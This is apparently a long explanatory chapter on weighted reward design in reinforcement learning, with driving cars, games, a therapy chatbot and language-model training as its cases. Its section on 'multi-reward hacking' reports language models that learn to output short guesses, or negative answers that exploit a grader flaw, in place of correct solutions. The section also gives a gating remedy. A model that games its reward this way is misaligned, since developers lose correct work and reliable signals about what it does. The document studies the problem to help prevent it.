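The usual defence of low penalties is that an agent can't learn under such numbers. At the start of training it drives badly and crashes on most trips. With a heavy penalty it correctly learns that it isn't safe enough to drive, so it stops moving and never gets the practice it needs. The table shows the largest penalty at which driving still beats staying parked, if arriving scores 10:

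| Share of trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 |

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with training, and that the designer should solve it there. A crash is just as bad however well the car currently drives, so the reward function shouldn't depend on the car's skill. They suggest starting with a low weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the car improves. With the table's numbers, the designer could move to a penalty of 90 once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. The low weights are gone by the end of training, so they don't change which policy is best. The designer could also start with a policy that already drives reasonably well.

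The reply is a convincing argument, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work. The last stretch may be the hardest, because a car that crashes once in 75,000 km has to drive that far in simulation to produce one example of a crash. Software can also undo the designer's choice. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving end up the same size.

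### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent and watched it drive, then changed the weights or the measurements and retrained it until they were satisfied.

Tuning the weights after watching the trained car would catch a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress. But the final weights may suit only the conditions they were tuned under, such as one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. If the team then compares its algorithm with another on the same reward function, the other algorithm is at a disadvantage. Knox and colleagues still accept tuning when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

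They also accept it for *reward shaping*, which means supplementing the points for results with hints about how to drive, as long as the designer keeps the hints separate. At least 13 of the 19 publications gave such hints, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty may speed up learning, but it also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. The designers of the racing agent reported that it took a poor line round the track partly because their reward function rewarded it for keeping to the middle. None of the eight closely examined papers that used hints separated them from the real objective. In the lecture, Knox recommends plotting the totals for both during training, so that the designer can see if the agent is getting better at following the hints and worse at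 the task.

Designing rewards by trial and error is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in a small computer game. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its task is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

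In the first part of the study, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by how well the agents did. When they repeated this after changing a single setting of the learning algorithm, the new rankings were almost unrelated to the first, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). This suggests that how good a set is depends on the algorithm's settings. They also compared four different algorithms on 107 sets, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained with one set averaged about 139,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 games with DDQN, a later version of DQN, and about 15,000 with A2C, a close relative of A3C.

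In the second part, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the four numbers, the algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus for an agent in the top ten. Afterwards, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on each person's reward functions with three standard algorithms. They called a person's final choice overfitted if one of their earlier attempts clearly beat it under at least one of these algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 people whose work they could assess (68%) had overfitted.

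That is a lenient definition of overfitting. The participants had good reason to tune their numbers to their own algorithm, and the numbers they finally chose may have worked well with it. Reusing those numbers with a different algorithm, as people often do with published reward functions, can cause problems.

More worryingly, 53% submitted numbers that made the wrong policy the best possible one, at least when the food and water were far apart, a problem that better training can't fix. One participant rated being fed and not thirsty as best (1.0), being hungry but not thirsty as fairly good (0.3), and being hungry and thirsty as worst (−1.0). The agent's best policy was then to stand by the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 points a step, because going to the food risked thirst on the way.

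Most participants (83%) set their numbers this way, judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that points add up over time. The roundabout agent's collision penalty seems to reflect the same mistake, since it is large relative to one step but tiny relative to a whole drive.

The study covers one simple game in which everybody knows what counts as success. For a car, people also have to agree on what success is. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) cites the driving review and this study as its evidence that experts still rely on trial and error.

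### How exact the weights have to be

Tuning would be less of a concern if a wide range of weights gave good behaviour. In *Automated Vehicle Behavior Design for Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues tried seven weight settings on a simulated street where a pedestrian wants to cross. The car could only brake or accelerate. It predicted the pedestrian's movements three seconds ahead and chose the plan with the lowest weighted cost for safety, performance and comfort. Safety depended on the distance to the pedestrian, performance on progress and keeping to the speed limit, and comfort on smooth acceleration. The researchers rescaled the costs to similar ranges and ran each setting 200 times.

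| Safety weight | Performance weight | Comfort weight | Closest distance | Time to destination | Car didn't yield | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 7.34 m | 9.75 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 6.48 m | 9.08 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 6.38 m | 8.78 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6.21 m | 8.91 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.85 m | 8.73 s | 3% | 1% |
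| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.20 m | 9.47 s | 2% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.33 m | 7.46 s | 5% | 1% |

With any of the four positive safety weights, the car always yielded and never hit anyone. Raising the safety weight from a third to 0.95 added about a metre of distance and 0.8 seconds. Safety weights from a third to a half gave nearly the same results, and the car with a performance weight of 0.5 was slightly slower than the one with 0.05.

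But every setting included a separate rule against collisions, which the car broke only when it couldn't stop in time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how dangerous a car with no safety weight would be without that rule. Also, 1% of 200 runs is about two collisions, too few to tell the settings apart.

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, found even more tolerance in a different field. They trained over 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it and an optional penalty for effort. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate, though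 the largest took twice as much training as a weight of 8. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference.

The effort weight was harder to get right. With three of the four effort measures, weights above 10 left the arm failing the task or able to press only the nearest button. In some runs it didn't move at all. The bonus weight also needed more care in a task where the arm followed a moving target and could earn the bonus at every step. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but a weight of 8 made the arm less accurate.

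The difference probably comes from whether the objectives conflict. An arm has to approach a button to press it, so the distance penalty and the bonus encourage the same movement, and their ratio hardly matters. An effort penalty discourages movement, as a safety penalty does in a car. Selder and colleagues advise leaving the effort penalty out at first and adding it only if the movement is unstable, which a car designer can't do with safety. Their results don't contradict those of Booth and colleagues either, because Selder and colleagues varied the weights, not the learning algorithm.

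### Money as a common unit

A designer can use prices instead of tuning weights. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring each drive by the change in net profit, in dollars, for everyone it affects. For harms and benefits that nobody buys or sells, the designer would use estimates of what people are willing to pay. A car's measurements would then all be in dollars, and the designer could add them up.

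Governments already do this for safety. The US Department of Transportation uses a *value of a statistical life* of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure applies to small risks. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also includes a value for travel time, so officials can weigh delay against danger.

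A car could do the same on the town street. Driving 20 metres at 5 m/s instead of 12 m/s takes an extra 2.3 seconds. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20 (a figure chosen for illustration), the delay costs 1.3 cents. At $14.2 million per death, slowing down is worth it if it reduces the pedestrian's chance of being killed by at least one in 1.1 billion. Somebody who values the passenger's time twice as highly would still slow down for a reduction of one in 550 million.

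The designer no longer has to argue whether safety is 70% or 90% of what matters. But the car has to predict differences in risk of around a billionth, and its errors could easily be larger than any disagreement about the prices.

Stating weights in money also makes indifference points easy to calculate. If a trip is worth $10 and the only possible cost is a fatal crash at $14.2 million, driving and staying parked score equally when the risk is one fatal crash in 1.42 million trips. This is only the break-even point, so a regulator may well want a stricter limit.

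Other outcomes are harder to value in money. Knox and colleagues tried to put a figure on breaking the law and found that the penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison time, with no obvious way to convert one into another. For passengers' comfort, they considered satisfaction surveys but thought repeat bookings might be better evidence. They knew of no driving agent trained on a financial score.

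Even official prices are disputed. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites criticism of a 2023 proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to double the value of a statistical life for children. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. A car that followed the proposal would accept twice as much delay to reduce a child's risk as to reduce an adult's risk by the same amount.

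### Comparing outcomes

Many people who couldn't assign a weight to half a metre of clearance could still say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. In the lecture, Knox sketches a way to use these preferences. The designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the totals rank outcomes as people do. Knox also said that there were no best practices yet for designing reward functions.

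Shi and Knox turned the sketch into a procedure in August 2026. Suppose outcomes A and B have measurements x_A and x_B, and w is the list of weights. If a person prefers A, the weights must satisfy

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

This rules out every set of weights that would give B the higher total. For the town car, let speed have a weight of 1, and suppose the designer knows only that a metre of clearance is worth between 0 and 80 points. Four questions narrow this down a good deal:

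| Would you give up this much speed for this much clearance? | Clearance weight at which they balance | Answer | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s for 0.25 m | 40 | No | 0 to 40 |
| 10 m/s for 0.5 m | 20 | Yes | 20 to 40 |
| 9 m/s for 0.3 m | 30 | No | 20 to 30 |
| 5 m/s for 0.2 m | 25 | Yes | 25 to 30 |

Each answer halves the range. With three weights that add up to 1, the possible settings form a triangle. Each pair of outcomes defines a straight line across the triangle, and the answer rules out the settings on one side. The method generates each pair so that the line passes through the middle of what is left, so either answer removes a large piece.

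For n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will accept. Halving ε therefore adds only a few questions per weight. Searching a grid is far slower, because eight weights with ten values each give 100 million combinations, and testing each combination requires training an agent.

Before asking any questions, the designer has to choose what to measure. Shi and Knox start from a list of objectives, ask why each one matters until they reach the most basic ones, and look for a measurable stand-in for each. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything. It treats an outcome as covered if the designer measures it directly or covers all its causes. For example, if only collisions and wear led to repairs, a designer who measured both could leave out repair costs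 and so avoid penalizing the same scrape twice.

The paper reports no experiments. Its procedure assumes that every objective has a good stand-in, which can be hard to find even in simple cases. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian would score badly on both. The procedure also assumes that the designer knows which outcomes cause which and that a weighted sum fits people's preferences. A weighted sum didn't fit the consultant choosing an office, whose exchange rate changed from one question to the next, but the procedure would still return a single weight for her.

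The method also needs a judge who doesn't make mistakes. Every question concerns weights that are still possible, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose the person in the example really values a metre of clearance at 60 points but answers the first question wrongly, which shrinks the range to 0 to 40. The person then truthfully answers yes to every later question, and the range closes in on 40 without any contradiction. A designer could guard against this by repeating some of the early questions in a different form.

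People will refuse a crash whether it would save them ten minutes or an hour, so asking about certain crashes shows only that the collision penalty should be higher. To find an upper limit, the designer has to ask about risks, such as whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save a minute. Knox's lecture calls for matching people's rankings of gambles as well as of certain outcomes. However, few people have a reliable sense of whether one in a million is a lot to risk for a minute, and official prices may be a better guide than their answers.

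### Learning from corrections and speech

A driver can also show a car what is wrong with its weights by taking the wheel. A simple learning rule compares the measurements before and after the correction and moves each weight in the same direction as its measurement. Suppose the driver steers away from a traffic cone, which adds 1 metre to the distance from the cone and 0.8 metres to the distance from the centre of the lane. The rule raises both weights, so the car learns to avoid cones and also to drive off-centre.

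*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the driver explain a steering correction aloud. If the driver says "stay away from the cones", a language model identifies the measurements the remark concerns, suggests how far to change their weights and gives a confidence score. The system combines this with the steering correction, mostly following the language model when the remark is clear and relying more on the steering when it is vague. The car plans with a goal vector, so it can use the new weights without retraining.

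In simulations with a cone and a puddle, the average squared error of the learned weights fell from 0.59 with steering alone to 0.08 with steering and language together. When language was used only to choose which weights to change, the error was 0.30. Abi Nader and colleagues then tested the system with 15 non-experts using a steering wheel in a simulator. The combination was more accurate than either steering or language alone, and the participants ranked it first. They found it easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. Some of their remarks, such as "move to the right lane", didn't correspond to any of the car's measurements. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the system avoided learning the wrong weights from this.

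Recording a remark, transcribing it and running the language model took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. At 30 km/h a car covers 23 to 50 metres in that time, so the new weights don't help until the next cone.

The system can adjust only the weights on measurements that the designer has defined. Abi Nader and colleagues also showed the participants how the car should drive before asking them to teach it. The results therefore show how well the system recovers a driving style that somebody else chose. Drivers who haven't yet decided how much room they want to leave may give less consistent corrections.

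## Whether a trained agent follows its weights

Choosing good weights achieves nothing unless the agent responds to them. If an agent fully maximized its weighted sum, raising one weight could never leave it with less of that measurement. Suppose a car with a clearance weight of g ends up with clearance c and speed s. With a higher weight h, it ends up with clearance C and speed S. Speed has a weight of 1 both times. Each result is the best available under its own weight, so

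gc + s ≥ gC + S

hC + S ≥ hc + s

Adding the two lines and cancelling the speeds gives

(h − g)(C − c) ≥ 0

Since h is greater than g, C can't be smaller than c. Trained agents only approximate this ideal, and some end up with less of a measurement after its weight goes up.

### New goals for the Doom agent

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested how their agents respond to new goals in the Battle scenario. They gave five goals, without retraining, to one agent trained on the standard goal of (0.5, 0.5, 1) for ammunition, health and kills and to two agents trained on random goals. The table shows average health and kills, in that order, at the end of an episode for four of the goals. The fifth goal, with weights of (−1, 0, 0), was to use up ammunition. All three agents did so, ending with fewer than two rounds on average.

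| Goal after training | Trained on (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 97.0 / 33.6 | 96.9 / 31.5 | 94.3 / 28.9 |
| Kills only (0, 0, 1) | −3.7 / 11.5 | 30.0 / 20.6 | 70.9 / 24.6 |
| Health only (0, 1, 0) | 2.7 / 2.6 | 77.8 / 6.6 | 69.6 / 7.9 |
| Pacifist (1, 1, −1) | −2.0 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 0.2 | 83.6 / 0.0 |

The agents trained with random goals did nearly as well on the standard goal as the agent trained only on that goal. But when only health counted, that agent's final health fell from 97.0 under the standard goal to 2.7. An episode ends when health reaches zero, so the agent probably died in most episodes. When only kills counted, it killed 11.5 monsters instead of 33.6. The agents trained with random goals did better, but they too had less health when only health counted, and fewer kills when only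 kills counted, than under the standard goal.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun give no cause for these drops, so both of the following explanations are inferences.

One possible explanation is that the goals were unfamiliar. The fixed-goal agent had trained on only one goal vector, and it had learned what follows each action only from episodes in which it kept fighting as usual afterwards. Its health predictions may therefore have assumed a style of play that it no longer followed. Training on weights from 0 to 1 raised final health under the health-only goal from 2.7 to 77.8. That agent had practised many goals, but never one with a negative weight, and under the pacifist goal it finished with only 4.4 health. The agent that had practised with negative weights finished with 83.6.

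The other explanation is that the agent doesn't look far enough ahead, since its predictions stop after 3.66 seconds. Ammunition that it picks up now may kill a monster ten seconds later, but the prediction doesn't include that kill, so the goal (0, 0, 1) gives the agent little reason to pick it up. The standard goal also puts weight on ammunition and health, so the agent has the supplies it needs for later kills. The leftover ammunition fits this explanation. The fixed-goal agent ended with 0.3 rounds on average when kills were the only goal, compared with 83.4 under the standard goal. Kills may likewise protect the agent's later health, because monsters that it doesn't shoot now can hurt it later.

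The table can't fully separate the two explanations. The kills-only goal sets the other weights to zero, which is an extreme value when training weights range from 0 to 1, so that agent rarely trained on anything close to this goal. Zero is an ordinary value when the weights range from −1 to 1. The agent with the wider range lost 15% of its kills when it switched to kills only, compared with 35% for the other random-goal agent and 66% for the fixed-goal agent. Unfamiliarity could therefore account for part of the loss even after random training. Training an agent on kills alone from the start would be a cleaner test. The agent that predicted only kills came close to this, but it also had no training signal about ammunition or health.

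If the second explanation is even partly right, some weights affect the agent's behavior in ways the designer didn't intend. For example, a delivery robot with a short horizon might return to its charger only because battery charge has its own weight. If the designer removed that weight to speed up deliveries, the robot could run out of charge and make fewer deliveries.

### Measuring controllability

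Five goals are too few to show how smoothly an agent responds. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* proposes a more systematic test. It defines controllability as how well changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour, and measures it for each objective with *Spearman correlation*. This is the correlation between two rankings of the weight settings, one by their weight on the objective and the other by the agent's return on it. The result is 1 if a higher weight always came with a higher return, −1 if it always came with a lower one, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

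The crosswalk simulations of Jayaraman and colleagues would score 1 across their four positive safety weights, because the closest distance to the pedestrian rose each time the weight increased. If two neighbouring distances had been swapped, the score would have been 0.8.

The score depends only on order, so a car that gained a millimetre of clearance at each setting would also score 1. A score below 1 isn't always a fault. When weights have to add up to 1, raising one lowers others, and the guarantee at the start of this section covers only a change in a single weight.

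The study used three games. In Tetris, the agent earns points for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, many snakes share a grid, eat food and the remains of other snakes, and lose points for collisions. In the third, a battle game, two teams of five gain experience, destroy towers and lose points for dying. For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents with a version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, that takes the weights as an input. They kept one agent that performed well and ran it with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

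| Game | Objective | Correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating remains | −0.66 |
| Battle game | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Battle game | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Battle game | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

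The Tetris agent followed its weights fairly well. When the researchers changed them halfway through a game, from speed and line-clearing to rotation alone, it soon began to rotate pieces far more often. For the snakes, the figures for food and towers are too close to zero to tell from chance, but snakes with a higher weight on eating remains reliably got less from eating them.

The study suggests that the reward design may be at fault. Before weighting, a collision subtracts 1 point, while food adds 0.1 and remains add only 0.01. With nearly all the weight on remains, the snake may have little reason to avoid collisions, and it can't eat once it is dead. This explanation is a guess, but it would make the snake's problem similar to that of the Doom agent, which also did badly at a single goal when nothing else kept it alive.

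Standard scores for multi-objective agents don't always show whether an agent follows its weights. In the earlier example, one agent could crawl when safety has the higher weight and race when efficiency does, while another does the opposite. *Hypervolume*, the most common score, measures how much of the space of possible results lies below the results an agent achieved. It doesn't depend on which weights produced which result, so the two agents get the same score. *Expected utility* does use the weights, but for each set of weights it takes the best result the agent achieved, even if that result came from different weights, so the two agents again get the same score.

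An agent can get the highest scores even if it ignores its weights. The researchers also trained ordinary PPO agents, which learn from one fixed reward and have no weight input. These had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in both Snake and the battle game. In the battle game, their hypervolume was 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the adjustable agent. The ordinary agent did reach better results, so the scores are not wrong. But a buyer who chose a driving system by these scores could get one that drives the same way at every setting.

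### When the easier reward wins

Both tests involved changing the weights after training. Weights that stay fixed can also fail to have the intended effect during training. Developers often train a language model on a main reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines why such a model may abandon the main task.

They start with a small mathematical model in which an answer earns a primary reward of 1 if it is correct and an auxiliary reward of 1 if it is short. The language model can guess or work the problem out. (It can also do something that earns neither reward, which training soon eliminates.) A guess is always short, and it is correct with probability η. Working the problem out produces an answer that is both short and correct with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and correct with probability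 ρ. The average rewards are:

| | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | η | 1 |
| Work it out | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

With equal weights of 1, guessing is ahead by

(1 + η) − (2η + (1 − η)ρ) = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, working the problem out gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing gives one 10% of the time. Guessing still has the higher total, 1.10 against 1.01, because a guess is certain to be brief, while working the problem out can still give a wrong answer.

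Li and colleagues proved that, with the two rewards treated equally, a model trained with GRPO ends up guessing, regardless of how it behaves at the start. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The proof concerns the average update in this simplified setting, without the randomness of real training. In one calculation, the model initially worked problems out 45% of the time and guessed 5% of the time. Training at first made it work out more problems, but it later shifted to guessing.

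Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer really wants. Suppose a correct answer is truly worth w_P and a short one w_A. Working the problem out is then better by

(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

Li and colleagues call the result *multi-reward hacking* if ρw_P > w_A, meaning the trained model guesses even though working the problem out is worth more. With true values of w_P = 0.9 and w_A = 0.1, the condition holds when ρ is above 1/9. Below that, the model solves the problem so rarely that a short guess is the better answer by the developer's standard. If the developer doesn't value brevity at all, any ρ above zero is enough.

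### How the weight cancels out

The obvious remedy is to train with a lower weight on brevity. In the small model, this works for an algorithm that maximizes the average reward, because it chooses to work problems out as long as the brevity weight divided by the correctness weight is below ρ.

GRPO, however, also divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the language model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and two of them are short. The table shows the results with two different brevity weights.

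| Brevity weight | Reward for short answers | Group average | Standard deviation | Short answers after rescaling | Long answers after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.217 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The rescaled scores are identical, so training pushes the model towards short answers just as hard with the lower weight. The weight makes a difference only in groups with at least one correct answer, and hard problems produce few of those. Li and colleagues calculated that when no answer can be both short and correct, and ρ is 0.2 or less, a model trained with GRPO ends up guessing, even if it began by working out 85% of problems. This happened with every weight ratio they tried, down to one in a thousand. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is low enough for the easy ones may fail on the hard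 ones.

They then trained real language models on difficult maths problems, with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The main measure is pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 tokens | 0.3% |
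| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 tokens | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 tokens | 20.7% |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on brevity | 0.213 | 9 tokens | 20.0% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 tokens | 33.2% |

With either weighted sum, the model wrote only a guessed number in the required format. It still beat the untrained model, whose answers averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off.

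A second experiment rewarded negative final answers, imitating a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with auxiliary weights between 0.1 and 0.5. At every weight, nearly all of the model's answers were negative by the end, though lower weights delayed this collapse. Its accuracy on single attempts was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 after training on correctness alone.

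The larger Qwen3-4B behaved differently with a weight of 0.1 on negative answers. It kept a pass@4 of 0.616 and gave negative answers only 4% of the time, although the same weight on brevity had ruined it. A longer run might have ended differently, since a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights kept up with the correctness-only version for most of its training before its accuracy fell to 0.044. A developer couldn't have known from one model or one auxiliary reward whether a weight of 0.1 would be safe for another.

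Replacing the fixed weight with a limit didn't help in the brevity experiment. Li and colleagues required at least half the answers to be short and let a Lagrange multiplier set the weight. Once the model met the requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still finished with a pass@4 of 0.222, presumably because by then the model was writing too few worked solutions for training to reinforce them.

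The problem also occurs in programming. When the models earned an extra reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, equal weights produced fast programs that didn't work. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose to make the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one, which they call gating. If P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a short one, the reward is

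R = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it is long or short, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. A group of eight wrong answers now has eight equal scores, so GRPO learns nothing from it and doesn't train the model to guess. Li and colleagues proved that, in the small mathematical model, training with this scoring settles on working problems out whenever λ and ρ are both above zero.

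This is still a weighted sum, but of different measurements. Multiplying it out gives P a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the product PA a weight of λ/(1 + λ), where PA is 1 only when the answer is both correct and short. Knox and colleagues' suggestion for trips that should both arrive and avoid a crash takes the same form.

With the gate, Qwen3-4B kept most of its accuracy, shortened its answers by 44% compared with correctness-only training, and gave the most answers that were both correct and short. With the reward for negative answers, its pass@4 was 0.632, almost the same as with correctness-only training. In the programming test with the 60-millisecond reward, its pass@4 was 0.595, compared with 0.593 for correctness-only training.

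But even with the gate, a model can raise its average score by trading correctness for brevity. Any correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one, as under strict priority. With λ = 1, though, a model that gives short answers and is right 60% of the time averages 0.60, while one that gives long answers and is right 90% of the time averages 0.45. This may partly explain why pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581 in the brevity experiment. Changing λ made little difference there. For Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.31 for correctness alone.

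For a car, the choice of λ would matter far more. Let P be 1 if a trip involves no crash and A be 1 if the car arrives. A parked car scores 1/(1 + λ). A car that sets out, and arrives unless it crashes, scores on average 1 minus its probability of crashing, so driving scores higher than staying parked when that probability is below λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the car would set out even at a 49% risk of a crash. Limiting the risk to one in a million requires a λ of about one in a million, so the designer must again choose the weight from an acceptable crash rate.

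Someone also has to choose the primary reward. Li and colleagues automate this by training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least. They reason that a reward the model can earn with an easy trick will pull it towards behaviour it almost never showed before. In the maths tests, the auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure chose correctness every time. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a reward matches what the developer wants, and that their method doesn't cover cases with several primary goals or none. The proof also assumes two rewards, each either 0 or 1. In most applications, the developer presumably knows which goal comes first and can skip the procedure.

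### Raising a penalty for unsafe behaviour

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments distracted from the main task, but a developer who adds a safety penalty wants the model to respond to it. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B as a therapy chatbot in conversations with simulated patients. An AI judge scored nine therapeutic skills from 0 to 1 and checked for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a patient's difficulty coping with daily life. The reward was the sum of the skill scores minus a penalty for each failure. They tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

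| Chatbot | Average skill | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained, penalty 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained, penalty 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Trained, penalty 0.2 or 1 | Training often unstable | Training often unstable |

Without a penalty, the chatbot became more skilful but slightly less safe. A penalty of 0.1 cut the failure rate by more than two-thirds without reducing its skill. Licensed therapists who rated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them also found a smaller improvement over the untrained model, from 0.38 to 0.20. The AI judge tends to raise false alarms. In a separate set of conversations, experts agreed with only about half of the failures it flagged.

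A penalty of 0.1 looks very low, because the chatbot could make up for ignoring a suicidal patient by improving one skill by a tenth of its range. It may have been enough because Huang and colleagues also used GRPO, with four conversations per simulated patient. If the chatbot shows similar skill in all four, even a small penalty largely determines which of them training reinforces.

Huang and colleagues report a different problem with higher penalties, which often pushed the total reward below zero early in training and left the chatbot too little room to explore. The untrained chatbot's skill scores add up to about 1.4, and it commits about 1.5 failures per conversation, so a penalty of 1 per failure cancels out its whole skill score. A negative total shouldn't matter in itself, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. The penalties probably outweighed the differences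 in skill, so that the chatbot learned little about therapy. It might help to start with a low penalty and raise it later, which is Knox and colleagues' remedy for cars that learn to stay parked.

People can also apply safety weights earlier, when they teach an agent what to prefer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this for a car in a simulated racing game. A person first says whether each of two short clips is safe. If only one is, the system automatically marks it as preferred. If both are safe, the person chooses the one they like better, for instance because the car gets further. The system turns each answer into a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to prefer the first clip. For example, the number might be 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe and the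 person likes the first better.

A network then learns to score driving so that its predictions match these numbers. If the total scores of the two clips differ by Δ, the predicted strength of the preference is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Δ has to be about 1.1 to match a strength of 0.75 and 2.2 to match 0.9. No finite Δ is large enough to match a strength of 1. Raising the safety weight from 0.75 to 0.9 therefore doubles the gap the network has to learn between the scores of a safe clip and an unsafe one. The car uses the learned scores to compare the predicted results of many possible manoeuvres.

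In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the car significantly safer, or give priority to the kind of safety that the user had ranked highest, such as avoiding other cars over avoiding potholes. Performance or other kinds of safety could get worse as a result. They also offer a proof that the learned scores will favour safe behaviour. The proof shows that answers involving safety have a stronger effect on training, but the network could still misjudge a manoeuvre that nobody has rated. The larger weights may not account for all of the improvement, because asking about safety first also changes the preferences. Users can then no longer choose a fast clip in which the car cuts across the grass over a slower one in which it stays on the road.

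## When the situation changes

An agent can follow well-chosen weights exactly and still behave badly, because the designer chose them with particular conditions in mind. For a car, conditions can change in four ways. The car may meet circumstances that call for a different trade-off, such as an ambulance behind it. One of its measurements may stop tracking what the designer meant it to represent. Its driving may affect something that nobody measured, which therefore has a weight of zero. Or a more capable version may find extreme ways to raise its weighted total that the designer never saw.

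### An ambulance behind, a child ahead

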